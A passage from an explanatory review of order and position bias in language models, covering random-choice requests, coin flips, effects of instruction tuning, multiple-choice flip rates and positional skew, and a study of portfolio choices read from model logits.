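With longer lists, the favoured place may not be the first. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* asked models for a uniformly random choice from five game commands. When the list was left, right, up, down, fire, they tended to choose "up", the third option. When it was up, down, left, right, fire, they tended to choose "left" and "right", the third and fourth options. A preference for particular words can't explain this change, but this is only an illustration, using one set of words in two orders.

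The same paper asked newer Gemini models to act as a security guard and choose one of four servers, A, B, C or D, to inspect, with each equally likely. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70.0% of the time, B 29.7%, and A or D the remaining 0.3%. An attacker who knew this could target D and succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a guard who chose at random. The servers always appeared in alphabetical order, so the experiment can't separate a preference for the letter C from a preference for the third place.

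Ansari found that models also avoided the ends of the range when picking a number. Base models returned 1 and N each 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as an average number in between, and instruction-tuned models almost never returned them. These were the only candidates that appeared in the prompt, which asked for an integer "between 1 and [N]", but appearing there evidently gave them no advantage. Ansari did not test lists or change the order of the options, and a low number in a range differs from an early item in a list.

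### Coin flips

In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) report that Llama-3 returned heads in all 660 of its coin flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. The prompts, "Flip a coin." and "Flip a fair coin.", don't mention heads or tails, so the result can't show an effect of order within the prompt. It shows a preference for the word "heads", which may be partly due to how often people write "heads or tails" in that order.

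The total also combines results from different temperatures. At temperature 0, even a slight lean toward heads produces heads every time, while at temperature 1 an unbroken run of heads requires a strong lean. The researchers also measured next-word probabilities after a different prompt, "Flip a fair coin. Result:", and Llama-3 gave heads a probability of only 0.625. That figure probably comes from a smaller version of the model, so it doesn't contradict the counts, but it shows how much the size of the lean can depend on the set-up.

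A later version of the study does test order. The models wrote sequences of 20 coin flips at a temperature of 1.5, from prompts that mentioned either heads or tails first. The table shows how often the sequence began with heads. The last two columns give the results of the two-order formula for those figures, and a negative number in the final column means a lean toward the outcome named second. Van Koevering and Kleinberg took the figures for people from earlier research.

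| | Starts with heads, heads named first | Starts with heads, tails named first | Lean to heads (log-odds) | Lean to first-named (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 67% | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 61% | 58% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 90% | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 | 50% | 80% | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 79% | 94% | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Qwen (7B) | 47% | 91% | 1.1 | −1.2 |

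Every model leaned toward heads. Only GPT-3.5 clearly favored the outcome named first, as people do, while three models clearly favored the one named second. The figures are rough because many responses at this temperature contained no usable sequence, including about four in five from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, averaged over the prompts tested. The largest differences, for Qwen and Llama 3, are more likely to be real than the small ones for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

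Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, studied how the wording of a biased coin's odds changes models' answers. They asked four models for a "0" or a "1" at 101 stated probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 calls for each. One wording gave only the probability of "1", another only that of "0", and two gave both. The table shows their scores converted to the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the share of "1" answers.

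| Wording | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-nano | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the probability of "1" | 25.1 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 20.5 |
| Only the probability of "0" | 24.5 | 29.9 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| Both, labelled P10 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| Both, labelled P01 | 16.4 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 22.4 |

Over this many calls, a fair random generator's error would average about 3 points by chance, and the error of a model that always gave the likelier digit would average 25. Stating both probabilities halved the error for Llama 3.1 but slightly increased it for DeepSeek-V3, so no wording was best for every model.

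The labels P10 and P01 suggest that the last two wordings differ in which digit comes first. If so, the error was 2 to 4 points smaller in all four models when "1" came first. The smaller error could come from a shift toward the first-named digit or away from it, so this result doesn't measure position preference.

### How sharpening amplifies a small lean

Sharpening means multiplying a model's log-odds by a number greater than one, as lowering the temperature does. It can turn a modest preference into near certainty. In the invented example from the paint passage, option A has log-odds of 1.4 when it comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, or probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35. Multiplying the log-odds by four gives 5.6 and −2.4, or probabilities of 0.996 and 0.08. Swapping the options now changes A's probability by about 91 percentage points, up from 45.

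Sharpening can also hide the effect of order. In another row of the same table, where the lean toward A's content was stronger, A's probability was 0.95 when listed first and 0.73 when listed second. Multiplying the log-odds by four raises these probabilities to almost exactly 1 and 0.98. The lean toward the first place is then four times as strong in log-odds, but it would be hard to see in 100 answers. In a sharpened model, order therefore tends to matter a great deal when the other influences nearly balance, and very little otherwise. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, "cat" and "dog" are an example of the first case, and "sun" and "moon" of the second.

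Training can also sharpen a model's next-word probabilities by spreading the logits further apart, and users may not be able to reverse this with the available temperature settings.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked gpt-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. A 70/30 split requires a gap of 0.85 between the two logits. Without the instruction about percentages, the gap between the top two logits was 6.50, or odds of about 665 to 1. The instruction moved the model further from the requested split, widening the gap to 14.75, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1. Even at the maximum temperature of 2, the odds with the instruction would be about 1,600 to 1.

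Without any percentages, the model always answered A. When the researchers swapped the percentages so that B had 70%, it answered B in all 200 calls. The instruction must therefore do more than multiply an existing preference for A, because multiplication could never make B the more likely answer. Its effect resembles that of the large s term in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shifts answers towards the option with the higher stated probability. The swap does not test the effect of order, because A and B kept their places.

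Jang and colleagues did vary the order of options in a different experiment, in which gpt-4o answered opinion polls in the role of people with various backgrounds. With a fixed prompt, gpt-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 of 100 combinations of person and question. On a set of 13 questions, shuffling the options between calls brought the overall results closer to those of real respondents. The share of answers that would have to change to match them fell from 48% to 42%. Changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words had little effect. Fifty identical answers are therefore weak evidence that a model would give the same answer if the options came in another order.

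### Which training stages cause the collapse

The marble study found that instruction-tuned models spread their probability less than base models did. In 2026, Jang and colleagues followed this change through the stages of training using OLMo-2, a family of open models with a published version for each stage. They asked each version for random picks from five distributions and measured the total variation distance, the share of picks that would have to change to match the target distribution.

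| OLMo-2 after | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Training to predict text | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 0.32 |
| Training on comparisons of better and worse responses | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.44 |

The distance grew at every stage. Because each stage builds on the one before, the table doesn't show what any of them would do alone. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the effect, since the distance also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B-v0.3, which was only fine-tuned on examples, according to its public description. Further training doesn't always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive extra training on code scored 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54.

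In these comparisons, only the base models received three worked examples in the prompt, which could explain some of the difference. A further experiment used the same prompt throughout and applied different amounts of the change that instruction tuning had made to the model's weights. In Qwen2.5, the average probability of the top answer was 0.59 with none of the change, 0.85 with all of it and 0.95 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that the tuning itself concentrates the probabilities, at least in models with seven or eight billion parameters.

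Ansari found the same pattern using exact calculations. Across 15 pairs of base and tuned models, every tuned model was less even than its base model when choosing a number from 1 to 30. The most extreme was Google's gemma-3-4b, whose distance from an even distribution rose from 0.135 to 0.966 after tuning because the tuned model gave almost all the probability to 17. The usual decoding settings contributed little. Discarding the least likely tokens, for example, typically added only 0.035 to the distance.

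In Ansari's results, the base model's most likely number was still the most likely after tuning in only three of the 15 pairs. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, with a probability of 0.18, while the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.99. Sharpening alone would not change the most likely number, so tuning both concentrates the probabilities and changes which numbers they favour. A tuned model's order preferences may therefore not simply be stronger versions of its base model's. A direct test would compare the two models under several orders of the same list, but Ansari's experiment and the OLMo-2 comparison each use a single order.

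Tuning improves some results. On the 70/30 choice, Llama-3.1-8B's distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after tuning. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) compared three small base models with their tuned versions, and all three scored slightly better after tuning. This was partly because the base models sometimes produced impossible values, such as a number outside the range.

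### Results for models from 2026

UnpredictaBench is a set of 448 problems that ask for one random result, such as the number of faulty parts in an inspection or the output of a short program. Each model answers every problem 100 times. A statistical test compares the answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution, and the model passes unless a mismatch that large would be extremely unlikely by chance. An ordinary random number generator passes every problem.

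| Model | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super (NVIDIA) | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than the much older GPT-4o, so newer models are not reliably better at this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the problems when the test used only two answers per problem. Its individual answers were plausible, and the failure showed only over many calls. These scores are for models with reasoning turned off. Turning it on raised the scores of three of the four models by one to four percentage points and left the fourth unchanged.

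GPT-5.4 did better on some of the simpler requests from Jang and colleagues. For the 70/30 choice, it gave its most common answer 77% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash gave one answer in 99% of calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers in 200 calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. Some recent models can approximate a simple distribution, but doing well on one request doesn't mean they will do well on others.

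The 20 problems in UnpredictaBench most relevant to order ask for a random shuffle of a short list. The score depends, in effect, on which item the model puts first. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all 20, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and the tiny Llama-3.2-1B each passed about 37%. A model could fail because it usually starts with the item from a particular place in the original list, or because it usually starts with a particular word. The main results of Abaskohi and colleagues don't separate these explanations. Doing so would require giving the model the same items in several starting orders.

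## Multiple-choice experiments: letters, positions and changed answers

Multiple-choice questions have right answers, unlike requests for a random pick, so an experimenter can count how often reordering the options turns a right answer into a wrong one. Developers also use multiple-choice tests to compare models, so they have a practical reason to care whether the order matters. Two of the most common tests are MMLU, with questions from 57 academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, with grade-school science questions. Nearly all the questions in both have four options.

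### Reading an answer from the letters

The usual prompt gives the question, then the options on separate lines beginning with A, B, C and D, then the word "Answer:". The next word should be one of those letters. The experimenter looks up the probability the model gives each letter and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. If the model's maker doesn't publish probabilities, the experimenter asks for a single letter and takes whatever the model writes.

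In the marble prompts, the next word was the colour itself, but here it is a label such as "A". If a model tends to continue "Answer:" with "A", that tendency raises the probability of whichever option is listed first, on top of any preference for the first position. An option's score therefore depends on its content, its position and its letter. Reordering the contents while the letters stay in alphabetical order changes each moved option's position and letter together.

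*One Bias Score, Two Factors* gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The researchers asked it which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options listed as heat, light, solar and electrical. The model correctly answered A. When they rotated the options so that "heat" moved to B, C and D in turn, the model still answered A each time.

| Option at A | Letter of "heat" | Probability of A | Probability of the letter for "heat" |
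|---|---|---|---|
| electrical | B | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| solar | C | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| light | D | 0.68 | 0.32 |

"Heat" kept a substantial probability in every order, so the content influenced the model, but not enough to outweigh the advantage of being option A. Anyone who ran the test only in its original order would have marked the model's answer correct.

Testing with a single order of options can also reveal a problem without identifying its cause. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times on 50 questions, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly. Its score of 84% had looked unremarkable. Because D was always the last option, either the letter or the position could have caused the extra answers.

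Besides order and labels, *ABCD* (2026) identifies two other possible sources of bias: the worked examples that often come before the question, and the method of extracting an answer from the model's output. The extraction method matters because the letter with the highest probability sometimes differs from the answer the model gives when it writes a full response. When they differ, the written answer is less affected by reordering the options, according to earlier work that *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarizes.

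### The first measurements

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. The paper reports the highest and lowest accuracy each model could reach if someone who knew the right answers chose the order of the options for each question. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% with the options in their original order, and reordering them could lower this to 84.2% or raise it to 97.3%. InstructGPT's score could range from 24.6% to 98.7%.

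These are extremes. An ordinary shuffle would change the total far less, because it helps on some questions and hurts on others. The range mainly shows how many questions a model could get right or wrong depending on the order.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that reordering the options changes a model's answer when the model is uncertain between its two or three leading options and also favors certain positions in the list. Both models were sensitive to order on a question that asks what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale. The leading options, "overpriced" and "expensive", are both reasonable answers.

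Their best evidence for the uncertainty comes from removing options. They asked GPT-4 to rank the five options of each question in a test of common sense, and the right answer was in its top two 95% of the time. When they deleted the other three options, accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.3% to 84.2%. The deleted options had therefore caused almost none of the errors, and the difficulty was in choosing between the top two.

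Weaker evidence comes from asking the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer. The answer was yes for over 94% of the questions that were sensitive to order. It might also be yes for most other questions, so this figure needs to be compared with the rate for questions whose answers didn't change.

With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to choose its leading option over the runner-up when the leading option came first and the runner-up last. InstructGPT was most likely to do so when the leading option came last and the runner-up first.

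### Separating letters from places

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested more models, 20 in all, and tried to find out whether the letters or the positions were responsible. They first moved the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. The table shows the resulting percentage accuracy for five of the models.

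| Model | Original order | Right answer always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| vicuna-v1.3-33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama-30B scored 14 points below gpt-3.5-turbo with the options in their original order, but 3 points above it when every right answer was at A. The models also favoured different letters. Models from the same family often differed even when they had the same training data, so uneven use of letters in that data can't fully explain the preference. Worked examples in the prompt could also change which letter a model favoured. Llama-30B avoided C with no examples and leaned toward it with five.

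The researchers measured the preference with recall. Recall for A is the share of questions with the right answer at A that the model gets right, and likewise for the other letters. A model with no preference should have similar recall for all four letters. The standard deviation of the four recalls measures how much they differ.

To separate the effect of letters from that of positions, they ran two more versions of the test. In one, they shuffled the letters, so the list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. If only position affected a model's choices, each letter would appear equally often in the favoured positions, and recall would even out across letters. In the other, they removed the letters, so gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out its chosen option.

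| gpt-3.5-turbo | Spread of recall, MMLU | Spread of recall, ARC | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% |

Shuffling the letters made little difference, but removing them made recall almost even. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter preference was a main cause of the imbalance, contrary to the common view at the time that models favoured certain positions. The imbalance remained when the numbers 1 to 4 replaced the letters, so it is not specific to capital letters.

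For gpt-3.5-turbo this is convincing. It is less convincing for the open models, because when the researchers removed the letters, they also changed how they read the answer, comparing the probabilities of the options' full texts, adjusted for length. Some of the drop in those models could come from the new method. Removing the letters also left a marked imbalance in llama-30B and falcon-40B, and it slightly increased the imbalance in two Llama 2 models on MMLU and ARC. Such an increase could occur if a model's letter preference had been offsetting its position preference.

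### Flip rate times positional skew

Researchers measure these effects in two ways. Some count how many answers change when the options move. Others count how often the model chooses each letter across all questions and check whether some letters receive more than their share. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* proves that an exact formula connects the two measurements.

The formula requires a balanced set of orders, in which every option of every question appears equally often in each position. The simplest way to produce one is rotation. A question with four options is shown in the orders ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA. These letters stand for the contents of the options, while the labels beside them stay in the order A to D. The model answers each question four times, once for each order.

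If the model chooses the same content in all four orderings, its answers fall on A, B, C and D once each, because that content appears under each letter once. This is true whether the content is right or wrong. Only questions where the model chooses different content in different orderings can therefore make the letter totals uneven.

Let F be the flip rate, the share of questions whose chosen content changes in at least one rotation. Let g(r) be the share of those questions' answers that fall on letter r. With K options, the share of all answers on letter r is

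f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K)

Each letter's departure from an equal share is thus F times its departure among the flipping questions. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor:

spread of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

where the positional skew is the standard deviation of g across the letters.

In an invented four-option test, the flip rate is 0.2 and the answers to the flipping questions split 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 across A to D. These shares differ from 0.25 by 0.30, −0.10, −0.10 and −0.10. The mean of the squared differences is 0.03, and its square root, 0.173, is the skew. The overall spread is 0.2 × 0.173, or 0.035. Calculating the spread directly from the shares of all answers, 31% for A and 23% for each other letter, also gives 0.035.

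A second model might have a flip rate of only 0.08 but answer A every time on the flipping questions. Its skew would be 0.433, the maximum for four options, and it would also answer A 31% of the time and each other letter 23%. Someone who saw only these totals couldn't tell the two models apart, though the first changes its answers two and a half times as often. Among real models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logic had nearly the same overall spread, but one had a higher flip rate and a lower skew than the other.

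A high flip rate doesn't necessarily produce any spread, because a model can favor different letters on different questions, and these preferences can cancel out. The formula doesn't explain why a model changes its answers, nor does it separate the effect of letters from that of positions.

Testing only the four rotations of the options understates how many answers can change. Four options have 24 possible orders, and the researchers tried all of them with some of the models. The average flip rate was 47% over the 24 orders, compared with 38% over the four rotations. The models ranked almost identically on both measures, so rotation is good enough for comparing models.

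Rotating the options also disrupts questions that depend on their order. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found that 78 of the 1,140 MMLU questions they used had an option such as "all of the above". If rotation moves that option to the top of the list, there are no options above it to refer to, so a changed answer may be reasonable. Such an option was the right answer to 41 questions, and the original test placed it at D in 37 of them. Low recall for D in the original order can therefore result from the difficulty of "all of the above" questions rather than from the letter or position.

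### What goes with flipping and what goes with skew

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* applies the formula to 41 open models, with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, and 12 tests with two, four or ten options. More accurate models changed their answers less. Across the combinations of model and test, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exact opposites. The correlation between accuracy and skew was much weaker, at −0.33.

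Part of the first correlation is unavoidable. Each question has only one right answer, so if a model's answer changes between rotations, at least one of its answers must be wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time across four rotations averages one wrong answer for every five questions, so its flip rate can't exceed 20%. In general, with K rotations, the flip rate is at most K × (1 − accuracy).

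The researchers checked whether this limit fully explained the correlation. With four options, the limit has no effect when accuracy is 75% or below, and the correlation in those cases was still −0.88. On tests with two options, however, the limit alone could explain the correlation. The link between accuracy and stability is therefore well supported for four or more options, but much less so for two.

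Within a test, answers changed mostly where the model's two leading options were close, as the rule for two orders would predict. The median AUC (area under the curve) was 0.85, meaning that about 85% of the time, a randomly chosen question whose answer changed had a smaller gap between those options than a randomly chosen question whose answer stayed the same. If the gap carried no information, the AUC would be 0.5.

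To check whether small gaps go with changed answers only because both are common on hard questions, the researchers looked only at questions that a model got wrong in every rotation. On some of these the model always gave the same wrong answer, and on others its wrong answer changed. The gap still separated the two groups, with an AUC of 0.76, so close competition between options goes with changed answers even when the model is always wrong. This is much better evidence for Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture than the models' own statements about their uncertainty, although it doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the changes.

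When reordering the options changed a model's answers, those answers tended to fall on the letters the model favoured. The researchers estimated how strongly each model favoured each letter from 5% of each test's questions, then checked where the changing answers fell on the remaining questions. They compared the two patterns using a cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The median cosine on four-option tests was 0.87, but it was −0.10 when the researchers reassigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters.

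Instruction tuning usually lowered the flip rate. Sharpening the probabilities can't explain this alone, because it doesn't change which option is most likely. The options' content must have gained influence relative to their letters and positions. But in some models, the answers that still changed became more concentrated on certain letters. The flip rate and the overall spread moved in opposite directions in about one in six of the pairs of base and tuned models where both changes were statistically clear.

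### Does reasoning help?

Hanna and Feng tested four models accessed through hosted services, using MMLU and ARC-Challenge. They asked each question with its options in every rotation, first requesting only the letter and then requesting brief reasoning before the answer. The table shows the MMLU results. "Repeat changes" is the share of 100 questions on which a model's answer varied over four calls with the options in the same order.

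| Model | Flip rate, letter only | Flip rate, with reasoning | Repeat changes, letter only | Repeat changes, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 13% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 21% | 3% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 34% | 1% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 53% | 10% | 27% |

Only GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate clearly fell. The differences for the other three models were small enough to be due to chance. On the easier ARC questions, letter-only flip rates were lower, ranging from 6% for GPT-4.1 mini to 30% for Llama. Reasoning slightly raised Claude's rate on these questions, from 8% to 11%.

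The flip rate alone doesn't show how much a model favours particular positions. With reasoning, Llama's MMLU accuracy rose from 59% to 66% and its flip rate barely moved, but the spread of its recall across positions fell from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points. This spread also equals the flip rate multiplied by a second factor, which here measures how much accuracy on the flipping questions depends on the position of the right answer. Dividing the spread by the flip rate gives about 10 points for that factor without reasoning and 1.5 with it, so Llama's answer changes favoured particular positions much less when it reasoned.

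The repeated calls, which kept the order the same, suggest a reason. Llama's answers varied on 10% of questions when it answered with a letter alone and on 27% with reasoning. A few sentences of reasoning give small differences between identical calls more chances to grow into a different conclusion. Some of Llama's 53% flip rate with reasoning is therefore probably variation that would have occurred without reordering. If so, reasoning reduced the effect of order on Llama by more than the flip rates suggest. The same caution applies to Qwen. GPT-4.1 mini's letter-only answers, however, were identical in all the repeated calls, so its 20% flip rate is almost entirely due to order.

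These results partly differ from an earlier one. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo to think step by step, and the spread of its recall fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and didn't fall at all on ARC. In the newer results, reasoning evened out recall in Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, but the spread grew in Qwen, from 2.3 to 3.6.

### Repeating the question to newer models

Variation between identical calls is an even bigger problem when measuring newer models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* includes a smaller experiment in which three recent OpenAI models answered 535 MMLU questions with one-letter replies. The last two columns of the table each compare two calls per question.

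| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Disagreement, same order twice | Disagreement, two different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna changed its answer more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 when the researchers reordered the options, but most of the disagreement between Luna's answers also appeared when they repeated the question without reordering it. Luna was the only one of the three models for which reordering made a statistically clear difference. None of the models showed a detectable preference for particular positions.

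Similar columns don't prove that order has no effect on the probabilities. Suppose a model picks each of two options half the time in the original order, but picks one of them 70% of the time after reordering. Two calls in the original order will disagree half the time, and so will one call in each order, because the original-order call has an even chance of matching whatever the other returns. The disagreement rate is the same even though reordering has shifted the probability by 20 points. Detecting the shift would take next-word probabilities or many repeated calls per question.

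### Easy questions and ceilings

In *Maya a1*, Google's gemma4-31b had very low flip rates in the rotation test on three sets of classification questions, such as whether a message is positive or negative.

| Questions | Number of options | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a text | 3 | 0.9% | 99.4% |
| Type of hardware failure | 5 | 2.4% | 96.6% |
| Sorting of support tickets | 3 | 0% | 96.6% |

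These rates are far below the 20% to 55% that Hanna and Feng found on MMLU, but the questions are also far easier. Another language model wrote them, then answered them without seeing the intended answers. The researchers discarded any question where the two answers differed, which would have removed many of the close calls, where answers tend to change. High accuracy also limits the flip rate, which couldn't have exceeded 1.8% at 99.4% accuracy with three options.

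Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, studied this limit by testing four models, including gpt-4o-mini and grok-3, on every possible order of the options. *Bits or permutations?* reports that the bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, too few answers were wrong to show a pattern.

Strong reasoning models already score very high on some demanding exams. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on questions from the admission test for US law schools and found that shuffling the answer choices had no meaningful effect on their performance. GPT-5 got 98.8% of 1,037 questions right in the original order. If it did equally well after the shuffle, at most 2.4% of its answers can have changed, because a changed answer must be wrong in at least one of the two orders.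 Order therefore hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether GPT-5 can answer such questions, but the result gives almost no information about what the model would do if two options were equally good.

### From right answers to equally plausible options

As in the paint example, reordering the options changes a model's top choice only when its bias toward a position or letter is stronger than its preference for an option's content. On an easy question, the content preference is strong, so the answer can stay the same even if the bias is considerable. When the options are equally plausible, there may be almost no content preference, so even a small bias can change the answer.

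In *Maya a1*, one version of the model had 93% accuracy on questions with 12 options, and the position of the right answer had no detectable effect on its accuracy over 24 random orders. When all 12 options were identical, however, the most probable position received 2.2 times the probability of the least probable one. The model had this preference on the ordinary questions too, but their content outweighed it. gemma4-31b was not tested with identical options, so its low flip rates don't show how it would behave on them.

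The flip rate is also a poor measure when the options are equal. Suppose one model gives the first of two identical options a probability of 0.51 and another model gives it 0.99. Both choose the first option in either order, so both have a flip rate of 100%. Only the probabilities show that position affects the second model much more.

Some flips in ordinary tests come from questions with more than one defensible answer. Goods in a shop could reasonably be described as "overpriced" or "expensive", even though the test accepts only one. A model that switches between them may still understand the question, so its flip rate overstates how often order causes a real mistake. Of the questions in a multiple-choice test, these are also the most like a bag with equal numbers of red and blue marbles.

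The marble prompts have no letters, so they resemble multiple-choice questions only in part. Zheng and colleagues found that removing the letters nearly eliminated the imbalance in some models. In those models, much of the order dependence in multiple-choice tests probably wouldn't carry over to a list in an ordinary sentence. More of it might carry over in models such as llama-30B, where a clear imbalance remained. A multiple-choice score in one format isn't enough to tell which kind of model is being tested.

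## Choices without a correct answer: portfolios, products, job candidates and rival texts

Some investors will accept more risk than others for a higher expected return, so a choice between a safe portfolio and a riskier one has no correct answer. The same is true of a choice between two good descriptions of a product or two well-qualified job candidates. Experimenters can't count mistakes on such choices, but they can test for an effect of order by offering the same options in both orders, or by offering one option twice under different labels.

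### Reading logits as utilities

Buchanan and Foster did both in June 2026 with twelve models, seven open and five hosted, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The prompt included an instruction to give the letter of the preferred portfolio and ended with "I choose Option". The researchers read the letters' logits in the open models. For the hosted models, they mostly sent each prompt 20 times or more and counted the answers. In the main experiment, no model reasoned before it answered.

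Their analysis uses a standard economic account of choice, in which each option has a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it. The account adds random noise to each utility and assumes the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities match the softmax formula exactly. A logit can therefore be treated as a utility, with the temperature setting the amount of noise. Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but anyone with an open model can read its logits directly.

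This equivalence doesn't show that a model has preferences about portfolios. It holds for any logits, including those of a model that always favours the letter A. Buchanan and Foster therefore fitted an equation that separates position from content:

u_A − u_B = α + κ(V_A − V_B), where V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is a portfolio's expected return and σ is the standard deviation of that return, both in percent. β measures how heavily the model penalises risk, and κ measures how strongly its logits respond to a portfolio's value. The position term, α, is the first option's advantage in log-odds, the same quantity as b in the paint example. Because the first option was always labelled A, α could reflect the label as well as the position. The researchers also tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that position matters more here.

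All twelve models were risk averse, though β varied almost fourfold between them. In the open models, the equation explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps after the researchers averaged out the effect of position.

### One portfolio under two letters

For the reflexivity test, Buchanan and Foster paired each of 170 portfolios with itself and calculated

reflexivity = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

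An even split scores 1, a split of 58 to 42 scores 0.84, and putting all the probability on one letter scores 0. Nine of the twelve models, including all five hosted ones, scored below 0.1. On average, those nine assigned more than 95% of the letters' combined probability to one of two identical portfolios.

The table gives the results for the open models. The fourth column divides α by κ, which converts the advantage of the first place into percentage points of expected return, with the risk term held fixed. The last two columns show how often a model chose the same place in both orders, meaning that position decided its choice. In a trade-off pair, one portfolio has both the higher return and the higher risk. In an equal-value pair, the fitted equation gives both portfolios the same value.

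| Model | Reflexivity | Position term α | First place, in points of return | Trade-off pairs decided by position | Equal-value pairs decided by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 1.38 | 2.2 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | −0.57 | −0.4 | 4% | 36% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.38 | 3.9 | 9% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.72 | 2.9 | 18% | 27% |
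| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 14% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 0.59 | 3.6 | 15% | 59% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best reflexivity score, partly because all its logit gaps are small. Its κ is about a fortieth of Gemma 4's. Its position effect is equivalent to 4.5 points of return, the largest in the table relative to a model's response to the portfolios themselves. Position also decided slightly more of its equal-value pairs than of Gemma 4's, even though Gemma 4 has the worst reflexivity score, so a high score doesn't mean that order rarely changes a model's choice.

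The scores also depend on the prompt's wording and layout. Ministral 3's score rose from 0.09 to 0.72 when the prompt presented the portfolios in a compact list, while Gemma 2's fell from 0.80 to 0.17 when the researchers rephrased the instructions in neutral terms. The direction of the effect can also change with the choice of portfolios. Qwen 3 8B favoured the portfolio listed first in the main set of pairs, but favoured the one listed second in ten randomly drawn sets, with an α of about −1.

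### How close the options have to be

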